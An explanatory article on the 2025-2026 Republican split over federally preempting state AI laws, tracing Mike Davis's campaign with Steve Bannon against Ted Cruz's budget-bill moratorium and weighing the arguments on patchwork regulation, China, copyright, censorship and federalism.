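# Mike Davis's disputes with Ted Cruz and the tech right over federal preemption of state AI laws

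## The proposal to block state AI laws and the Republicans who divided over it

Mike Davis is an American conservative lawyer and lobbyist and an ally of President Donald Trump. Since 2025 he has fought Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the investor David Sacks and others in the technology industry over whether Congress should stop the states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). All of them belong to the Republican coalition. The first attempt was a budget bill provision that Cruz steered in the Senate. It failed on 1 July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Davis also took part in the fights over later attempts.

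Davis was chief counsel for nominations from 2017 to 2019 to Senator Chuck Grassley, who then chaired the Judiciary Committee. He left to found the Article III Project, which campaigns for conservative judges. He also founded the Internet Accountability Project, which advocates stricter oversight of large technology companies. Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 and so controlled that committee's part of the budget bill. Sacks, a venture investor, joined the White House that year as Trump's adviser on AI. He belongs to the tech right, the technology investors, founders and political allies who want light regulation of AI. Davis and Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide who hosts a political podcast, belong to the populist right, which distrusts large technology companies and accepts regulation to restrain them. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed Cruz's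 provision and later negotiated with him over it.

### Preemption, with and without a federal rule

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer it from a statute's structure and purpose, for instance because nobody could obey both the federal and the state rule. The AI provision proposed in 2025 was an example of express preemption.

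Congress normally replaces the state rules it overrides. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) traces this pattern through a century of new technologies. When many states began considering food-labelling bills in the late 1980s, manufacturers asked Congress to override them. Congress wrote strict national rules, which the states could enforce but not change. In 1967 it overrode state rules on vehicle pollution and let only California seek a waiver. Congress also usually leaves some categories of state law in force, and legislators call these exceptions carve-outs.

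In this debate, a moratorium bars states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not federal rules replace them. If Congress suspends a state's AI law without setting a federal standard for companies to obey instead, the people that law protected must rely on existing general laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination.

There is some doubt about whether Congress can block state AI laws without regulating AI itself. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court ruling that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also sets up a federal scheme regulating private conduct there. Supporters of the moratorium could point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Frazier and Thierer (2025) cite in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. That act blocked certain state taxes on internet access and electronic commerce without putting a federal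 tax in their place. But it covered only a narrow class of taxes, whereas AI is used in nearly every line of business.

In 2024, forty-one states passed 107 laws dealing directly with AI, according to an NYU Center on Tech Policy count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins. Most were narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Only Colorado put broad duties on developers, who would have to document their systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as housing and employment. Supporters of preemption use the word "patchwork" for the prospect of a company having to follow many different state laws at once.

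### From a think-tank paper to the House bill

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, brought the idea of an AI moratorium to Congress. He proposed it in *Getting AI policy right through a learning period moratorium*, which the institute published on 29 May 2024. His moratorium would have bound the federal government as well as the states. It would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, any licensing scheme and any open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempted state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Thierer accepted that it would need carve-outs for areas of traditional state authority, such as education, insurance and law enforcement, and he conceded that preemption would be hard to draft because AI touches almost every field. Six days later he presented the plan to the Joint Economic Committee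 of Congress in written testimony titled *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024).

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its own version of the moratorium on a Sunday night in May 2025. According to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer said he had written none of it, though he praised it as ambitious. The committee placed the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large tax and spending bill that carried much of Trump's programme, and the House passed the bill on 22 May.

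AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) archives the House language. The section's first part gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Its third part was a moratorium that barred states, cities and counties, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban covered both existing and future laws. The section omitted Thierer's limits on new federal rules, so Congress and federal agencies could still regulate AI, but it did not require them to.

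The moratorium broadly defined an "automated decision system" as any computational process, including ordinary statistical modelling, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced or replaced a human decision. Steve Elkins, a Democratic state legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the moratorium would probably override that law's provisions on profiling, even though they don't use the words "artificial intelligence". Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, told the IAPP that he did not expect the moratorium to override state privacy laws.

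The House text also had exceptions. States could still enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties, and laws whose main purpose and effect was to help the spread of AI. Frazier and Thierer read a further clause as an exception for general laws, such as consumer protection statutes, that apply equally to AI and comparable non-AI systems. On that reading, most ordinary state law would have survived. But the drafting was less clear, because it joined the conditions with "and". Read literally, it exempted a general civil law only if that law was also meant to promote AI and had that effect.

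### How Cruz tied the ban to broadband money

Republicans put the proposal in a reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill, because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget, or if their effect on it is merely incidental to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether a provision complies, and keeping one that doesn't takes 60 votes.

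A plain ban on enforcing state laws looked likely to fail under Senate procedure. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, a Republican who wanted the federal government to set the rules, told Fortune (2025) that he was unsure the House ban could pass that test. So on 5 June Cruz's committee dropped the House wording and wrote the moratorium into the law governing a grant programme (Roll Call, *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*, 2025).

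The programme was Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment, or BEAD, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet, with $42.45 billion for the states. In the version that Cruz published on 25 June, under the new name of a "temporary pause", the mechanism had four parts:

1. Congress would add $500 million to BEAD, which could pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband.
2. A state to which the Commerce Department committed BEAD money after the bill became law could not enforce its AI laws for ten years.
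3. The department could not commit money for spending by a state that broke this condition.
4. The department could also take back grants from such a state, and states would have to certify in their regular reports that they were complying.

Cruz had rewritten the moratorium as a condition of a grant, so it counted as budget business. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this approach on 22 June, according to a briefing by the law firm Mintz, *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*. The moratorium also looked less coercive in this form, since a state could in principle refuse the money.

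Cruz maintained that states risked losing only the new $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reproduces a statement in which his committee insisted that a state that took none of the new money would face no conditions. His office added that the government had already committed the older BEAD funds, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the new money.

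Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that all $42.45 billion was at stake. Her argument in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* depended on the word "obligated", which in federal budgeting means legally committed, though not necessarily paid. The federal government had obligated the original money to the states, but the states had not yet obligated it to the companies that would lay the cable, and the draft also restricted money meant for those companies to spend. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and had already passed laws on generative AI. On her reading, Utah could not pass that money on to broadband companies until it certified that it was not enforcing those laws, even if it never asked for money from the new fund.

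In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, took a position between the two senators. They agreed with Cruz that the bar on new commitments covered only money that became available after enactment, but argued that the power to take grants back had no such limit. A state that accepted even a small share of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, perhaps by accident, could lose its whole broadband grant. A state that declined the new money was safer, but if the Commerce Department withdrew its old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the moratorium would apply when the money was awarded again. They also thought that private companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws, whatever the department chose to do.

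Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran BEAD, undercut Cruz's account. On the day the revised text came out, he posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end the chaos of fifty different state laws. A voluntary grant condition could do that only if every state accepted it. The provision also contained no standard in the sense of federal rules for AI companies to follow.

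The parliamentarian also had doubts. On 26 June, Bloomberg reported that she had advised Cruz to rewrite the provision, and a new draft appeared the next day. The liberal Center for American Progress had criticised the funding clause at length in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). It then added an update acknowledging that the new draft dealt with nearly every problem it had raised about the older money, though one phrase still worried it. The two lawyers, Arnold and Bullock (2025), were less satisfied. In a memo of 26 June, they had judged that a court would most likely read the provision as applying to all $42.45 billion, and when they published it they added that the problem was still relevant to the text of 30 June. Cantwell's charge was strongest against the draft of 25 June. After that it depended on details of wording that the two senators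 were still arguing about when the final votes began.

### Where Republicans stood by the end of June

Cruz led the supporters in the Senate, who included Thom Tillis of North Carolina. In the House, Jay Obernolte of California argued for a moratorium, and in the administration Lutnick promoted the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* lists the outside backers, including three conservative groups that campaign for low taxes or free markets: Club for Growth, Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform. It also lists the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups.

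The Republican opponents were more varied. The Texas Tribune counted Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the provision's most ardent critics in the Senate. John Cornyn, Cruz's fellow Texan, had concerns about it but was reluctant to see federal regulation. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* (2025) reports that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, then came out against the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to strike the moratorium. The House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hardline conservatives, sent Republican senators a memo opposing it.

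Cantwell's staff listed Davis among the opponents in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), citing an interview he did with Bannon. The list also includes two conservative groups, the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as the Teamsters, the AFL-CIO and the AI company Anthropic.

Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats appeared ready to vote to remove the provision. If all of them did, four Republican votes would be enough, and the Tribune had already named four Republican dissenters.

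## How Davis and his allies helped defeat Cruz's moratorium in July 2025

On 29 June 2025, the day before the Senate began its final round of votes on the budget bill, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and added exemptions for state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. In return, Blackburn dropped her plan to offer an amendment deleting the moratorium, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025).

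Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which shields musicians from unauthorised AI imitations of their voices. Days earlier she had privately offered Cruz tougher terms, which Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025) describes as a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws. She also needed Cruz's help with another bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* (2025), an issue of an AI policy newsletter, cites a Politico report that she accepted the compromise partly to improve that bill's chances.

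### Why Davis called the compromise worse

On Monday morning Davis told Bannon that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", Tina Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge, July 2025). Davis gave no legal reasons in that conversation, but the amendment's wording provides one.

The Congressional Record for 30 June 2025 prints the amendment's full text. The moratorium remained a condition on the new federal money. The amendment exempted "generally applicable" laws and listed examples, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity. To qualify, a law had to be able to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase the amendment did not define.

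Suppose a state that had taken the money had a law requiring any company offering a companion chatbot to check users' ages and block sexual conversations with children. The law also let parents sue a company that failed to do so.

The state could not enforce this law for five years unless an exemption applied. One exemption covered laws that helped companies deploy AI, which this law does not do. The other let a state impose design rules or civil liability on AI systems through a generally applicable law. The state would point out that the amendment named child online safety as an example. A chatbot company would reply that the law burdened AI disproportionately, because it applied only to AI products and would require nothing of a messaging app on which only humans talked to children. If a court agreed with the company, the law would not qualify for the exemption, even though its purpose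 was child safety.

Bullock and Arnold, the Institute for Law & AI lawyers who had criticised Cruz's earlier drafts, applied the same reasoning to the ELVIS Act. In a commentary published just before 10 p.m. on Sunday, they concluded that the act would probably lose its exemption because it almost exclusively targets AI systems and their output. They thought the burden condition was unlikely to apply only to the last item on the amendment's list, common law (the body of rules that courts develop case by case), because a comma separated the condition from the list and common law is too general to single out AI. They expected companies to sue over the sentence even if a court read it differently.

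The compromise was worse than the previous draft in some respects, but it halved the length of the ban. A law aimed only at chatbots would probably have failed to qualify for an exemption under the previous draft too. The new burden test did more damage to broader laws. According to Bullock and Arnold, the previous draft had exempted generally applicable laws without any such test. Under the compromise, statutes on data protection or facial recognition, which the previous draft might have spared, could lose their exemption because they weigh heavily on AI. Davis's description therefore fits those laws better than it fits the chatbot law, for which the main problem was that the compromise offered protection it might not deliver. The Consumer Federation of America, which had no evident connection with Davis, also objected to the burden test. In *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous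 for Consumers* (2025), it said the senators had made the provision worse for the public and better for AI companies.

Supporters of the compromise read the same sentence differently. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the amendment simply named some types of general law that the moratorium would exempt. Reason magazine reported that Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, thought the new wording made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. A state defending its chatbot law could have used his argument, since a court might hesitate to read the amendment in a way that gave the listed examples almost no effect. But Blackburn would have been relying on a judge to choose that reading.

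### The campaign of 30 June

Davis called Bannon at about 8 a.m. on Monday and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*, Bannon's podcast. Bannon was preparing to cover the budget bill's many other disputes and, according to Nguyen, had assumed that Blackburn's agreement settled this one, but Davis persuaded him otherwise. For hours that day, the two men and other guests attacked the provision as "AI amnesty", their name for freeing AI companies from state law without imposing federal rules. Davis told viewers to call their senators.

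By Davis's own account afterwards, 3,000 people contacted their home-state senators a total of 9,000 times. That would average about 90 contacts per Senate office, though Republican offices presumably received more than Democratic ones.

Davis and Bannon also worked in private. Bannon told Nguyen that he spoke to Blackburn as soon as Davis went off the air that morning, and assured Blackburn that his audience supported her and that she did not have to compromise. The two men offered to back her if she left the deal, and discussed strategy with Senate staff. By 2 p.m., a Republican-connected lobbyist was texting Nguyen that Blackburn seemed ready to offer an amendment deleting the moratorium after all.

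At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that Blackburn would vote against the moratorium, but a Republican aide told reporters that Blackburn still supported the compromise. Two hours later she confirmed Bannon's version in a statement calling the current language "not acceptable". At about 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to strike the whole provision, with Cantwell as co-sponsor.

Blackburn's switch mattered because the count was so close. By Nguyen's count, Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and the Democrats brought the Senate to 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on and provided the 51st vote. The Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, another moderate, as a co-sponsor. Nguyen's count did not include Ron Johnson, whom The Texas Tribune had named among the critics a few days earlier.

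Cruz had not yet conceded. "The night is young," he told a reporter from Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet. The reporter estimated that three Republicans were likely to vote no, in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025). Davis replied online that there were more than three.

### What Davis told Trump

Supporters of the moratorium hoped that Trump would endorse the compromise and win back Republicans who opposed it. He had apparently approved it in private. Cruz later told the Senate that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" when they spoke. But Trump had said nothing specific about the moratorium in public, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

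Davis wanted Trump to stay silent, but accounts differ on how he pressed for it. Nguyen reports that he made calls to the White House and told "the key people in the Trump administration" not to support the provision. In AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Davis says he texted with Trump directly and advised him to remain neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Transformer reports his claim that he spoke to Trump. Davis may have done all of these things, but each account rests on his word, and none quotes a White House official confirming that he reached Trump or changed his mind.

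Trump was rumoured in Washington to be making a statement at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, but he made none. Davis had asked for his silence, though Trump may have had reasons of his own. He wanted the bill passed by 4 July, and Marjorie Taylor Greene had said she would vote against it in the House, where Republicans held a very narrow majority, if it still contained the moratorium. Endorsing the compromise would have meant spending effort on one disputed section of the bill.

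### The 99 to 1 vote

At about 4 a.m. on 1 July, Cruz formally proposed the compromise, gave a short speech and withdrew it. He suggested that senators adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which does not record individual votes, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a roll call. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, then voted to delete the moratorium. Thom Tillis, who had supported the moratorium in June, cast the only vote to keep it.

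Fifty-two of the 53 Republican senators voted against the moratorium, but the sequence of events suggests that not all of them opposed it. The provision had already lost its majority when Cruz gave up, so a vote to keep it would only have put a senator on record in favour of a measure that many governors and parents' groups opposed. The count therefore seems weaker evidence of the populists' strength than Nguyen takes it to be.

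Mowshowitz reproduces an explanation of the vote by Chilson, who had defended the compromise. Chilson said that Republican leaders arranged a unanimous vote to reunite their members before the vote on the whole bill, and to signal that the tally was not a real count. He called the outcome "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but Cruz's request for a voice vote and the counts from a few hours earlier are consistent with his account. Mowshowitz accepted the explanation even though he was glad that the moratorium had failed. It is unknown how many Republicans would have voted to delete the provision in a contested vote, but the known critics and co-sponsors number about half a dozen.

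In his speech, Cruz said that the compromise would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out, and reminded senators that in their chamber "your word is your currency". He blamed "outside interests", naming China, several Democratic politicians, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and left-wing groups. He did not mention Davis, Bannon or the Republican governors. Blackburn thanked him for his work and said that there had been problems with the language. She added that Congress had failed to pass laws on emerging technology, while the states had acted.

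The House passed the Senate's version, which omitted the moratorium, on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day. Davis told Fox Business, in *Trump's 'big, beautiful bill' has been handed a major victory* (2025), that the removal was "a major victory". Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn had stopped the Kids Online Safety Act's remaining momentum by walking away from a deal with Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee. Blackburn said she remained committed to passing that act with Cruz.

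### How much Davis caused

Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Their view is somewhat credible because many of them had wanted the moratorium to pass and were counting votes throughout the day. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, said that events had gone basically as Davis and Bannon described them on Bannon's show, but this is weaker support because he was endorsing their own account. The timing also supports the claim, since Blackburn changed sides within twelve hours of Davis's call and Bannon knew of her decision before she made it public.

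Blackburn's office disputed the claim that Bannon had persuaded her. A week after the vote, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) cited the 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who had spoken out, and did not mention Bannon or Davis. That omission is weak evidence, because a senator would rather cite governors than a podcast host. But the motives Axios attributed to her, defending Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety, predated Monday's broadcasts.

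A stronger rival explanation for Blackburn's withdrawal is the flaw in the amendment's text. Bullock and Arnold published their analysis about ten hours before Davis called Bannon, and Transformer reports that advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday. Some of those groups were well outside Davis's circle. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, warned that the "disproportionate burden" wording left even the ELVIS Act exposed. Cantwell's staff included the group's statement in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Transformer concludes that Blackburn was willing to compromise while she believed the deal protected children and artists, and withdrew when she learned that it might not. That is consistent with what she had privately sought from Cruz before the deal.

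Other opponents had also campaigned for weeks. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, said that it had led a coalition of more than 140 organisations and that its campaigns had prompted over 100,000 people to contact Congress. That is more than thirty times the number of people Davis claimed, but it is also the group's own figure and covers a longer period. Senators also heard from bereaved parents. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes a letter from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup, in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), that pressure from a wide range of groups was key to the defeat. These groups included the NAACP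 and the National Association of Evangelicals.

Much of this opposition existed before the weekend, however, and Blackburn had still made the deal. On Monday she learned of the legal problem while Davis and Bannon were promising her the support of Trump's own voters. The legal problem gave her a reason to withdraw, and the promise made it safer to do so in a party under pressure to finish the president's bill. Davis deserves credit for seeing early that the compromise could still fail and for getting Bannon to fight it that day. But without at least one more Republican, Blackburn's switch would have produced only a tie, and the votes of Collins and Murkowski are much harder to attribute to *War Room*, since neither senator depends on its audience.

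Davis's influence on Trump could have mattered more than any of the calls to senators, but the evidence for it is the weakest. An endorsement from Trump on Sunday or early Monday might have kept Blackburn in the deal. By 1 a.m. on Tuesday, she had filed her amendment and Collins had joined her, so Trump would have had to win back senators who had already publicly committed.

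## What Davis, Cruz and the tech right argue

Cruz and Davis both say they are defending conservatives and small businesses against concentrated power. Cruz mainly fears government, especially Democratic legislatures that would write rules for the whole country and Democratic attorneys general who would enforce them against start-ups. Davis is mainly worried about companies, and on Bannon's show in June 2025 he called Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" that had spent decades crushing competitors and silencing conservatives, according to a RedState transcript.

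Cruz distrusts the biggest companies too. While Democrats still controlled the Senate, he warned of a "Big Govt-Big Tech" takeover of AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. He thinks regulation strengthens the biggest companies by driving out their smaller rivals. Davis instead blames the government for leaving the biggest companies alone. His main example is Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

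### The patchwork

Thierer told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months (*AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*). He asked the subcommittee to picture a founder in a dorm room who faces hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. Such a founder usually can't hire lawyers to deal with them, as a large company can. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm lobbied for preemption, wrote in a post that "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025).

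Thierer also warned of a "Sacramento Effect", in which California's rules become national policy because companies find it easier to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Some Democrats shared his concern, including Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed the broadest state AI law but later asked Congress to override it and endorsed a federal moratorium.

The figure of 1,000 bills overstates the burden, since most never become law. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) adds that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with state rules. But federal agencies set the main safety standards in all four industries, so the comparison supports adding federal rules more than relying on fifty separate sets.

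In response to the lack of federal AI rules, Thierer argued that general laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products already cover most harms. The Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* replies that a government that wants seatbelts in cars has to require them. A general law on defective products may provide compensation after an injury, but it doesn't require a chatbot company to check a child's age in advance.

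The two sides also disagree about whether blocking state laws would make Congress act. Senator Todd Young of Indiana, a Republican, saw the moratorium as a "hand-forcing mechanism" that would push Congress to write national rules, the IAPP reports. Governor Sanders of Arkansas predicted, in a column quoted by The Daily Signal, that industry lobbying would paralyse Congress, as it had on social media and children. Her prediction seems more plausible, because companies that had already escaped state law would have less reason to accept federal rules. In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2025) therefore wanted Congress to pass standards before overriding conflicting state laws. In September 2026 Congress had dozens of AI bills before it, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.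 Lawyers were still urging Congress to act that December.

According to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*, Davis acknowledged the industry's concern about inconsistent state laws, including laws that might require biased algorithms, but insisted that uniform national rules must contain safeguards. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation proposed a narrower remedy, with Congress blocking only state bills that followed the approach of California and Colorado.

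Colorado's law, the preemption camp's main example, was halted without a new statute from Congress. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) reports that the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit against the law, that the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that a court blocked the law three days later. By June 2026, Colorado legislators had advanced a narrower replacement. Opponents of a moratorium can cite this as evidence that courts and voters can correct a bad state law. Supporters can reply that companies spent two years preparing for a law that never took effect as written.

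### China

Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation in June 2025 that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be handing a gift to communist China. He also compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, saying that the United States had regulated the internet lightly, Europe had regulated it heavily, and American companies had come out far ahead. Thierer made the same comparison in his testimony. But Europe also had smaller capital markets and many languages, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from regulation. Thierer didn't estimate how much state AI laws would slow American developers.

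Davis rejected the argument that competing with China justifies taking copyrighted content. "We don't have to steal content to compete with China," he told The Verge in May 2025, in an interview that Futurism's *Tug of War* quotes. He added that America doesn't use slave labour to compete with China either. On Bannon's show he said that Google and Meta had done China's bidding on censorship for years and were only pretending to compete with it.

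His reply is a fair answer to anyone who uses China to excuse unpaid copying. It doesn't answer Cruz's wider point, because a state law on hiring software or chatbots could still slow a company that had paid for every book it used.

Dorsey answers more directly, arguing that a country wins the race by getting people to use AI and that Americans won't use what they distrust. She cites surveys in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States considered AI products more beneficial than harmful, and in which about three in four people said that safeguards such as regulation would make them trust AI more. But people often don't act as they tell pollsters they will, and the survey questions were about regulation in general, so the surveys are weak evidence for having fifty separate state systems.

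*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, argues that Frazier and Thierer exaggerate the costs of regulation and play down the costs of having none. A related document from the New York State Senate contends that American and Chinese companies build similar models by similar methods, so any lead will be small and brief, and that trillion-dollar companies can easily afford to comply. That may be true of Google, but it doesn't address Thierer's example of a founder working from a dorm room.

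### Copyright

Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it copyrighted. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it turns the original into something new; the nature of the original work; how much was copied; and the effect on the market for the original.

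Davis says commercial AI training fails this test. In the same Verge interview, excerpted in beSpacific's *Elon Musk’s apparent power play at the Copyright Office completely backfired*, he said that large platforms taking everyone's content and making money from it is "the opposite of fair use." Technology companies reply that training transforms the material into something new.

A May 2025 report from the US Copyright Office gave Davis some official support. It found some commercial AI training unlawful, particularly where a developer obtained works illegally and used them to produce competing content. Trump fired the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, almost immediately, according to Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025). Sources told The Verge that they blamed Elon Musk and Sacks for the firings at the office, but this was their belief about the two men's motives and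 is undocumented. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, disputed the report's legal reasoning in *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs* and urged courts to follow precedent instead of the office's speculation.

The courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in authors' lawsuits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but said that other authors might win with a better case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each ruling depended on the facts of its case.

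On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters and against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a rival search tool on thousands of summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning threatens the makers of chatbots and image generators. But Ross's tool only found existing court opinions, and according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI. Williams (2026), in *Where US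 Courts Stand on AI Training*, still considered the wider question open in November.

Davis therefore presents his position as settled law, though courts have accepted it in one setting and rejected it in another. His position is strongest where an AI product competes with the work it was trained on, as Ross's did.

His copyright argument also has less to do with a moratorium on state laws than he implied. Copyright is federal law, and Congress already bars states from creating equivalent rights. The moratorium would not have stopped authors from suing AI companies for infringement, though it did threaten related state laws, such as Tennessee's protection for musicians' voices. Davis's argument is stronger as a case for what a federal AI law should contain. The Article III Project later praised a Blackburn bill because it would require companies to obtain creators' consent before training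 on their work.

### Censorship

On 23 June 2025 Davis told Bannon's audience that AI companies could "just ignore" laws in Florida and Texas that make it harder to censor conservatives. Both states passed the laws in 2021 to limit how large social media platforms remove or demote users' posts.

His claim has some basis in the House version of the moratorium, which defined automated decision systems broadly enough to include the software platforms use to score and rank posts. A platform could have argued that Texas was regulating its ranking system.

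Texas would have had a good argument that its law survived under the exception for general laws, as Frazier and Thierer read it, because the law applies whether an employee or a program removes a post. A court might have read the unclear drafting differently. But by the time Davis spoke, Cruz's committee had replaced the House text with a condition on federal broadband money, which Florida and Texas could in principle refuse. Cruz also insisted that his version did not affect generally applicable laws.

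Davis also did not mention that courts had already blocked both states from enforcing the main restrictions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the two cases back to lower courts and indicated that Texas probably could not dictate which posts a platform shows in its main feed. The First Amendment was a much bigger obstacle to these laws than the moratorium.

Cruz also made a censorship argument, which doesn't match the law's text either. He said that Colorado's law "turns AI into the left's DEI police" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that someone asking an AI system for directions to a supermarket would get advice on sex-transition surgery for a child. The law's anti-discrimination duties had nothing to do with requests for directions. A more serious version of his fear is that officials could use rules against bias to pressure companies over their models' output.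 The conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway made a similar argument in September 2026, warning that supporters of AI regulation want "ongoing censorship and control" after Trump leaves office (quoted in LaChance, 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*).

### Federalism

Marjorie Taylor Greene said she could not imagine "destroying federalism" by barring states from making AI laws for ten years. Ron Johnson opposed setting any federal standard yet. "Let the states experiment," he said, in a remark that the Tech Oversight Project collected. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* argues more fully that nobody knows which AI rules work, and that competition between states shows which ones are good and which are bad.

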